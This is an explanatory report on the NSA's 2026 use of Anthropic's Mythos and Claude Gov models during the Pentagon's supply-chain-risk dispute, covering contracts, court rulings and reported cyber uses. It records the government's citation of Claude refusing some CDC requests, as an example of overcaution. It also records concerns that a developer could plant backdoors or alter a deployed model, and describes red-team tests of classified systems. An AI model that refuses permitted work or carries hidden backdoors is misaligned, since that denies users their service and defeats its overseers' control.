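# The NSA's continued use of an Anthropic model during the May 2026 chip shortage

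## What did officials say the White House had authorized in May 2026?

On 22 May 2026 the New York Times reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to keep using an advanced artificial intelligence model from Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, a formal finding that the company's products endanger national security and must stay out of the department's systems. Officials told the newspaper that the NSA was still using the model because the government's classified networks were short of the newest AI chips and the model offered a way around the shortage. Dustin Volz and Julian Barnes wrote the article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*.

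### The agency, the company and the classified cloud

The NSA collects signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and helps secure the government's classified systems. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* lists wiretaps, undersea cables and partnerships with companies among its methods, and cyberattacks on foreign adversaries among its tasks. Unlike the CIA, which is an independent agency, the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, as Reuters noted in a story the Hawaii Tribune-Herald published as *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). The department, usually called the Pentagon, now also uses the secondary name Department of War, which appears in the court papers. The NSA was therefore using a supplier that its own department had excluded, and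 the permission reportedly came from an official outside the department.

Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, analyze documents and write computer code. It was already an established supplier for secret government work when the dispute began. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first developer of frontier models, the most advanced kind, to put them on classified government networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Anthropic also builds versions of Claude for national security customers, called Claude Gov, which it says run on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing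 business.

Mythos is a newer line of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore did not offer the first version, Mythos Preview, to the public. In April 2026, it gave the model to about 50 partners through a program named Project Glasswing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

Wiles had dealt with Anthropic before the Times named her. On 17 April she met Amodei to ask about Mythos, the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, and according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the talks covered the use of Mythos inside the government, among other subjects. Reuters described the talks as the first about working together since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The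 meeting makes it plausible that Wiles made a decision about the NSA five weeks later, but doesn't prove it.

That decision involved the classified cloud, a group of data centers whose computing power customers use over a network. These data centers are physically separate from unclassified ones, with stricter security and no connection to the public internet. Intelligence agencies run most of their classified AI models there, mainly on networks that Amazon Web Services operates. Companies cannot quickly convert a commercial data center to secret work, so an agency may lack hardware that businesses already have.

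### The report of 22 May

Citing "U.S. officials", Volz and Barnes wrote that Wiles "has authorized the National Security Agency to continue to use an advanced model" from Anthropic to work around the shortage, despite the designation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted their article, which is mostly about chips and money and mentions Wiles only in that sentence.

The word "continue" means that the NSA already had the model. That fits Axios's 19 April report, in which two sources said the agency was using Mythos Preview. Reuters could not immediately verify that account. If both reports are right, Wiles let the NSA keep using a model it had started using at least a month earlier. The chip shortage would then explain why the NSA kept the model, but it may not explain why the agency first adopted it.

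Volz and Barnes did not name the model in the sentence about Wiles. In the next paragraph, they describe Mythos as Anthropic's new model and say which chips it can run on. The officials are not on record as saying that Wiles authorized Mythos in particular, though most readers will assume so from the order of the paragraphs. Anthropic had other models in government use, including Claude Gov.

Officials also said that Anthropic and the government were finalizing a classified agreement that would let the NSA keep its access to Anthropic products. The agreement would leave out the "any lawful use" term that the Pentagon had demanded and would keep the model away from Americans' data. On 22 May it was still in draft, while Wiles's authorization was already in force. The authorization seems to have been meant to cover the period before the contract was signed, but the reporters did not say whether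 it would lapse after signing or what would happen if the two sides never signed.

The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to get the spy agencies advanced chips and the facilities to run them, but Congress had not yet granted it. The administration was also moving $800 million within existing budgets to get computing capacity sooner. Volz and Barnes gave no price for the Anthropic contract.

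The public budget papers do not show whether the $9 billion request reached Congress. On 24 June the administration asked for $67.1 billion in extra defense funding, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) lists $12.1 billion of it under "Other Classified Programs". That amount is large enough to cover the chips, but the published request gives no breakdown.

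### How well supported is it?

The account of the authorization comes from unnamed officials. Volz and Barnes cited "current and former U.S. officials" for the chip request. For Wiles's decision and the contract, they cited "U.S. officials" without saying how many there were, which agencies they worked for, or whether they had seen an order or only heard of one. These officials knew the terms of an unsigned classified contract and could describe the White House's hopes for it, which suggests that some of them were close to the negotiations. They may also have had an interest in talking, because Congress had not yet voted on the $9 billion, and an official who wanted that money had good reason to describe a shortage so severe that the NSA was relying on a blacklisted company. That possible motive is a reason for some care about what they emphasized, but it gives little reason to think they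 invented the decision.

Only two people spoke on the record in the article, and neither confirmed the authorization. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, spoke of the intelligence agencies' general need for the best chips and models. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesperson, said that officials conduct sensitive deliberations seriously and do not leak them to reporters, and he dismissed the reporting as "selectively sourced, unverified claims" meant to produce headlines. He did not mention Wiles, the NSA or Anthropic. His remark about leaks does not confirm the authorization, because he also called the claims unverified, and a White House could issue the same statement about a true story or a false one.

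Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment because the work was classified. The NSA, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, also declined, and the chipmaker Nvidia did not reply. Volz and Barnes reported no Pentagon comment on the authorization, even though the Pentagon's own designation was at stake. Such silence is normal for classified work and is little evidence either way.

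No authorizing document is public, so it is unknown when Wiles gave the permission, whether she put it in writing, how long it was to last and what work it covered. It is also unknown whether she consulted the Pentagon.

Later reports support the broader claim that the NSA was using Anthropic's technology, but only one report describes Wiles's part in it. In June, according to TechSpot, the Financial Times reported that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The same month, Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cited two people who said that parts of the NSA had lost a newer Mythos model. Neither account mentions Wiles. Defense One also relayed an official's remark to The Economist's defense editor that the NSA's red teams, which are authorized to attack systems to expose their weaknesses, had drawn their authority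 to use Mythos from Project Glasswing. That is a different basis from a decision by the White House chief of staff. Both explanations can be true if they concern different teams or models, but together they show how little outsiders know about who permitted what.

### What the retellings added

Other outlets repeated the story and stated some of its details more strongly. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* reports that the NSA is using Anthropic's AI "because there is no alternative". The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* is more careful, calling Mythos "supposedly the only short-term fix", but it credits that judgment to the Times, where it does not appear. Volz and Barnes reported that the agencies could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks, but not that every other model was unavailable. They also described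 another workaround, which was to do some of the work on unclassified networks and accept the risk of exposing secrets.

The obstacle was also partly legal. Three weeks earlier, the Pentagon had signed agreements to bring other companies' models onto its classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven companies, including OpenAI and Google. But OpenAI's contract did not cover the NSA, according to the Times, so the agency would have needed a separate deal even if it had the right chips. The original report supports little more than the claim that the NSA had no ready alternative from OpenAI.

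The retellings also enlarged Wiles's role. The Decoder wrote that she "personally" approved the arrangement, and Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets* says she signed "an exceptional waiver". Volz and Barnes wrote that she authorized the use but did not mention a signature or a waiver. The difference matters because a waiver is a legal instrument, and a reader who believes one exists will think the conflict with the designation has a known legal answer. Ynetnews also treats the contract as signed, although officials had said the parties were still finalizing it.

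Officials told the Times that the Pentagon considered "any lawful use" important for the military, while the White House saw no need for it for intelligence agencies. This disagreement over a contract term gives some basis to another version, which has Wiles "overruling" the Pentagon. But to overrule the Pentagon, she would have had to set aside an objection or an order concerning the NSA's use, and the reporters described no such objection. The Pentagon may have resisted the arrangement, accepted it or asked for it.

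The Next Web and Ynetnews both link the blacklisting to Anthropic's ownership, and The Next Web also cites foreign investment. Neither explanation comes from the Times, which traced the dispute to the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, written by lawyers in The National Law Review, likewise begins its account with a disagreement over restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude.

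### Timeline, February to December 2026

The dates below refer to both Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Section 3252, a separate defense procurement law. The Pentagon issued a designation under each, and the two designations had different outcomes in court. Dates without a named source come from the Congressional Research Service or the reports discussed above.

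- 27 February: President Donald Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces the supply chain risk designation.
- 3 March: Hegseth issues the formal determination under Section 4713, The National Law Review reports; an order to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days follows.
- 9 March: Anthropic sues in two courts, one for each law.
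- 26 March: A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the Section 3252 designation and Trump's directive.
- April: An appeals court in Washington leaves the other designation in place, according to TechSpot.
- April: Anthropic releases Mythos Preview to selected partners.
- 17 April: Wiles meets Amodei.
- 19 April: Axios reports that the NSA is using Mythos Preview.
- 1 May: The Pentagon announces its classified-network agreements, without Anthropic.
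- 22 May: The New York Times reports Wiles's authorization.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations and a related model, Fable 5, to the public.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for all customers.
- 19 June: Some NSA analysts learn that they will lose access to Mythos, according to Defense One.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions.
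- 27 August: The California judge strikes down the Section 3252 designation.
- 25 September: The appeals court in Washington upholds the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one.
- 13 October: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, reports.
- 27 October: Anthropic announces a government-wide discount agreement, the subject of Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*; the designation stands.
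- 18 November: The administration urges the court to refuse a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.
- Early December: Anthropic's petition is still pending.

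## Why had the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk?

The designation resulted from a failed contract negotiation. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, as he had threatened to do three days earlier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of these months, because Judge Rita Lin had access to the government's files and the negotiators' emails. Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, but the government did not dispute her chronology.

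### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A usage policy listed what the Pentagon promised not to do with the model. This policy was looser than the commercial one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

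The Pentagon did not object to the limits for a long time. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its AI office awarded the company the two-year July 2025 contract. The district court found no discussion of a supply chain risk in the record until after the contract talks became public.

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon launched the platform in December to give its 3 million personnel access to commercial AI models, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. For the first time, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions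 but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Hegseth meanwhile made the demand a general policy. On 9 January the Department of War (2026) issued his memorandum on AI strategy, in which he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wrote that the department must have models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. The order applied to all suppliers, but Fortune (2026) reported that by late February Anthropic was the only one of the four companies with July 2025 contracts not supplying the military's new internal network.

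On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the department could choose among many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", although his memorandum had given officials until 8 July to put the term into contracts.

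Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or it could invoke the Defense Production Act, treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory. They made sense together as ways to pressure Anthropic, but not as judgments about risk, because a department that feared sabotage would have little reason to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying it.

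### The two refusals and the Pentagon's reply

Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly because of what the law allows. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but Amodei argued that powerful AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He did not object to lawful foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, so the refusal did not affect much of the NSA's ordinary work.

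Amodei used "lethal autonomous warfare" to mean weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but objected that current models were not reliable enough to control them and could endanger troops and civilians. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but according to Amodei, the Pentagon did not accept.

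Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied on 26 February that the military had no interest in either use, and DW quoted him as calling mass surveillance of Americans illegal. The Pentagon still would not put those limits in the contract because, Parnell said, it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). The Pentagon was defending the principle that it makes those decisions itself, and it would have given up that principle by accepting even a limit it never expected to reach.

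The word "lawful" did not resolve Anthropic's concern, because Amodei was worried about surveillance that is still legal, which Parnell's assurance did not cover. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) noted that few laws limit what the government may do with AI. The Pentagon sent new contract language that week, but Anthropic said the language made "virtually no progress" on either limit, ClickOrlando (2026) reported.

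The Pentagon had some practical grounds for its position. Michael later testified in writing that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable. Government lawyers also cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the CDC was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

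Anthropic denies that it sought any part in military decisions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such decisions belong to the military and that the company's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control beyond the usage policy. Anthropic's account and Michael's may describe the same offer. Anthropic could have meant the phone call as a way to relax a limit in an emergency, while Michael heard it as a requirement to ask permission.

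On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The president's order, the directive and the designations

The government responded with several measures in just over a week. They applied to different people and had different legal bases, though news reports often call all of them "the ban" or "the blacklisting".

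| Measure | Whom it bound | What it forbade | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's order, 27 February | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology and any future business with the company | None for most agencies; six months for the Pentagon and similar users |
| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Contractors, suppliers and partners of the US military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | None for these companies; Anthropic was to serve the Pentagon for up to six more months |
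| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and companies supplying its national security systems | Anthropic's products and services in purchases for those systems | Effective immediately |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's products and services in Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | Effective immediately |
| Removal memorandum, 5 or 6 March | All parts of the Pentagon, and contractors in their Pentagon work | Anthropic's products on Pentagon systems and networks | 180 days |

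Trump posted his order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline expired. It was the only one of these measures that applied to the whole government, including agencies such as the CIA. Both designations covered only the Pentagon's purchases. Trump also threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. Several agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform.

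Hegseth posted his directive on X a little over an hour after Trump. He ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred anyone doing business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. Taken literally, the ban would have applied to Amazon Web Services, which operates most of the classified cloud and, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), owns at least a tenth of the company's stock.

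Hegseth had no legal power to impose that wider ban. Anthropic said so the same evening in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), and the government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute supported it. Yet Hegseth had not withdrawn the ban by late August. The formal designations were narrower. They barred defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon but let them keep using it for other customers, as appeals judges noted in an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*.

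Hegseth signed both designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letters the next day. Some accounts date the designation to 5 March because the Pentagon confirmed that day that it had informed the company (Toropin, 2026).

The two laws overlap but define the risk differently. Congress passed the older one, Section 3252, because it feared that foreign powers and other enemies could tamper with technology the military buys. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, a category that includes systems used for intelligence activities and would therefore cover much of the NSA's work. Section 4713 refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and adds "or otherwise manipulate" to its list of harmful acts, as The National Law Review explains. An American company with no hostile purpose fits that wording more easily, and the difference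 later helped produce opposite rulings on the two designations.

Section 4713 also has a stricter procedure, which normally requires the Pentagon to notify a company, show it the basis for the proposed designation and give it 30 days to respond. Hegseth skipped those steps by invoking an exception for urgent national security needs. Anthropic argued that the need could not be urgent because he had also ordered the company to keep serving the military for up to six months. A sudden withdrawal might have disrupted operations, so the transition period does not by itself show that the fear was false. But it makes it harder to explain why the Pentagon could not wait 30 days for Anthropic's answer.

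In the removal memorandum, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told staff how to get rid of the software. Neither designation included these instructions. The district court dates the memorandum 5 March, while CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* and Anthropic's brief give 6 March. Davies allowed exemptions for critical national security work, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

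Hegseth's six-month deadline for removal would have fallen on 27 August and Davies's 180-day deadline on 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memorandum from Davies, dated 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and set the deadline at 29 September. She also removed the phrase calling Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The California court had temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation a week earlier, which may explain the change. All three deadlines fell well after the 22 May report about the NSA.

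### The Michael memorandum

Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael's four-page memorandum arguing for it is dated the following Monday, 2 March. It was the only risk analysis the government produced for the Section 3252 designation, and Anthropic says the Section 4713 file contains a memorandum by him making the same arguments. Michael was also the Pentagon's chief negotiator with Anthropic, so he was assessing the risk posed by a company he had just failed to reach an agreement with.

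He wrote that Anthropic was trying to give itself an "operational veto" by insisting on contract limits stricter than the law, and he concluded that this alone met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it believed the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. In his view, the model's performance could also degrade, or "drift", as Anthropic introduced new data. And because nobody can fully inspect how such a model works, it might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret means of access).

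The last part of the argument was about the company's attitude. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, then when, as he put it, the company claimed a role in approving operations, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also objected that the company's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had commented to another contractor on one operation. The record does not show what the executive's concern was, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

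The Pentagon dropped its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, after about three weeks. Michael repeated it in a court declaration on 17 March, calling it "reasonably likely" that the company would alter the model or shut it off. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling the district court that access after deployment was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

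Anthropic had submitted a detailed technical account that the government did not rebut. Once the company delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access, change or shut down the model, or read what users type into it. The model also does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone can use it.

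The remaining concern was that Anthropic would deliberately build a flaw into a future model. This is more serious than the first concern because a developer shapes a model's behavior in training, and a well-hidden flaw could be difficult to find. But the government offered no evidence that its tests would miss one, and it controls when a new model goes into service. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. If the NSA did adopt Mythos Preview in April, as Axios reported, it accepted the kind of new model this concern applies to.

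Without the technical differences, the government's case against Anthropic in particular rested on trust, and its own conduct fits poorly with that case. On 2 March, Michael described the company as an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designations the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later also cited an angry internal message in which Amodei accused the Pentagon of lying. Amodei apologized for its tone on 5 March. The message cannot have prompted the designation, because the press published it only on 4 March.

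The Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic without calling it a security risk. Agencies can end contracts for convenience, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another provider. Government lawyers answered that ending a contract would not prevent Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. That argument has some merit, since Claude reached the Pentagon largely through other companies' platforms, but Michael did not make it in his memorandum.

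Judges later disagreed about the motive. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while the appeals court in Washington found that the contract dispute was the cause. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's finding, because he demanded a contract term, not an end to the criticism. Yet Michael listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons a "potentially manageable" negotiation had become a threat to national security.

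## Which Anthropic models was the NSA using, and for what?

The Anthropic model that Wiles let the NSA keep using was most likely Mythos Preview. Before 22 May 2026, it was the only Anthropic model that reporters had specifically said the agency had. The NSA probably also had Claude Gov, but the evidence for that is about the intelligence agencies as a group. Mythos 5 is unlikely because Anthropic did not release it until 9 June.

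According to press reports, the NSA used Mythos to test its own networks and to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. It also reportedly explored how useful the model could be for offensive cyber operations, meaning intrusions into foreign computer systems. The network tests are the best supported of these uses, because officials described them while correcting a senator's account. The evidence on offensive operations is weaker and does not show that the NSA has used Mythos in one.

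### Claude and Claude Gov

Anthropic's models reached the intelligence agencies through other companies. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, announced that they would work with Amazon to bring Claude to national security officials. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said the models would help spy agencies and the military process large amounts of data. According to Anthropic, Palantir had built Claude into work on classified networks by July 2025.

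The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov for about three months when Anthropic announced it publicly in June 2025. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that only people working in classified environments could use the models. Claude Gov refuses fewer requests involving classified material than ordinary Claude. Anthropic said it was also better at understanding intelligence documents, languages and dialects important to national security, and cybersecurity data. A person familiar with the product said it could run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). The NSA would be an obvious customer for such a model.

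There is little direct evidence that the NSA was a customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote about intelligence and defense agencies in general, as did Amodei in February when he listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. An unnamed administration official made the broadest claim in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, saying, "All the intel agencies use Anthropic." That would include the NSA, but the official was speaking loosely about the Pentagon's dispute with the company and did not say which product the agencies used.

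Anthropic may know little about what the agencies did with Claude Gov. A monitoring tool scores the risk of each prompt to the model, but the district court found that Anthropic has no access to those scores and the tool cannot block anything.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing. The company attributes the model's skill in computer security to its strength in writing and reasoning about code. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated tests had run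 the faulty line five million times. Developers had fixed both by the time Anthropic described them.

Anthropic had an interest in promoting Mythos, but outsiders also found the model powerful. ProPublica reported that a Microsoft manager told engineers in a recorded meeting that Mythos lived up to Anthropic's claims. According to a slide at the meeting, the model had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offense than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026).

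More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the administration in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift its restrictions on the models, which is easier to justify if other models can match them.

Anthropic named 11 outside partners for Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It said that more than 40 other organizations also had access but did not name them. It later put the initial total at roughly 50. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced about 150 more. Defense One gives 150 as the size of the whole expanded program, but Anthropic described those organizations as new, which would make the total about 200. In October the company said it would move Glasswing's members into a broader program for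 vetted security professionals.

Anthropic created Glasswing for cyber defense. Members were to find and fix flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source programs. They could use Mythos through Anthropic's own service or through the commercial clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The announcement does not mention classified networks, so the NSA would have needed another way to run Mythos there.

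According to the district court, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos before letting anyone outside the company use it, and later gave access to "government partners". The company wrote in April that its talks with officials covered the model's offensive and defensive capabilities.

### What reporters learned in April

Several agencies wanted Mythos as soon as they heard of it. When agencies asked about it, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises them, said it was looking into the matter. Two sources told Axios that agencies might get access within weeks. Officials disagreed about Anthropic's motives, and one accused it of using "fear tactics" about hacking to win support in the government.

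Amodei met Wiles and Bessent on Friday, 17 April. Anthropic told Fox News (2026) that they had discussed cybersecurity, America's lead in AI and AI safety. A White House official told Fox that any new technology needs a period of technical evaluation before the government might use it, which makes adopting Mythos sound like a future decision. Sources also told Axios that the next steps would concern departments other than the Pentagon, which, taken literally, excluded the NSA.

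Yet on Sunday, 19 April, Axios reported that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview. It had two sources for this, but only one each for the claims that other parts of the Pentagon were using the model and that the NSA was among Glasswing's unnamed members. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model. It noted that other organizations were mainly scanning their own systems for weaknesses, but this doesn't show that the NSA was doing the same. The NSA probably did not get Mythos as a result of Friday's meeting, since an agency could hardly have obtained and deployed it over a weekend.

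On 30 April, Bloomberg reported that the NSA was testing Mythos to find flaws in popular software, including Microsoft's, citing a US official and another person familiar with the matter. Yahoo Finance carried the story as *NSA Testing Anthropic's Mythos to Find Flaws in Microsoft Tech*. *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reported that the agency was also comparing Mythos with its other tools for this work.

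The NSA could use such results for defense, by telling Microsoft about a flaw so that the company can fix it, or for spying, by keeping the flaw secret and using it against foreign targets that run the same software. Bloomberg reported, according to Digital Today's summary, that the agency's mission includes both finding and exploiting flaws. Microsoft was running Mythos on its own products at the same time, so it might soon have found and fixed any flaw that the NSA kept secret.

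### The report on offensive operations

On 4 June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had placed about six "forward-deployed" engineers (employees who adapt a product at the customer's site) at the agency, where they were reportedly guiding its use of Mythos and customizing the model for particular applications. The newspaper cited people familiar with the arrangement (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

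The Financial Times left open whether the engineers were helping with live operations and whether the NSA was using Mythos in any active campaign. Its sources said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. TechSpot attributes this judgment to one person, while *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) attributes it to two. Either way, it is an opinion about what Mythos could do and does not describe anything the NSA had done. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency had "begun exploring" offensive use after trying Mythos on its own systems and then on Microsoft's. This description is more cautious than most headlines and fits the reported details better.

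The reported work would not have crossed either of the limits Anthropic had defended against the Pentagon, and the company's usage policy already allowed offensive cyber operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* likewise supposed that Anthropic saw no conflict with its values. It also said the supply of Mythos to the NSA was exempt from the Pentagon's ban, but it gave no source, and the other accounts of the Financial Times report do not mention an exemption.

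The engineers' presence seems slightly at odds with Anthropic's court evidence that its role on Pentagon systems ends when it delivers a model. The two accounts are compatible if the engineers worked on site under the NSA's control, because that would not give the company remote access to the model. But Anthropic employees who tailor a model to particular tasks presumably learn something about those tasks, so the company may have known more about the NSA's use of Mythos than about most government use of Claude.

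### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 11 June that Mythos had needed hours, not weeks, to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's organization for operations in computer networks. Warner was speaking at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*), and he gave the example to argue that the government should require tests of the most advanced models before their release.

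Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI* recounts how The Economist quoted the remark in an article about Mythos and social media users turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, the magazine's defense editor, who wrote the article, responded on X that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out that caveat. Joshi later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood Rudd, who had spoken of hours and not weeks but was describing the work of red teams on internal networks.

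On 23 June an official told the Associated Press that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies to test highly secure government systems with Mythos (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*). The model found some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Warner's talk of breaking in conflated finding vulnerabilities with exploiting them.

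The finding is still serious after the correction, because Mythos found weaknesses in some of the government's best-protected systems within hours. The official gave no figure for how many systems were affected, so "almost all" depends on Warner's account of what Rudd told him. It is also unclear what access the testers started with. Someone who already has an account on a classified network has a much easier task than an outsider, who would first have to reach a network that isn't connected to the internet.

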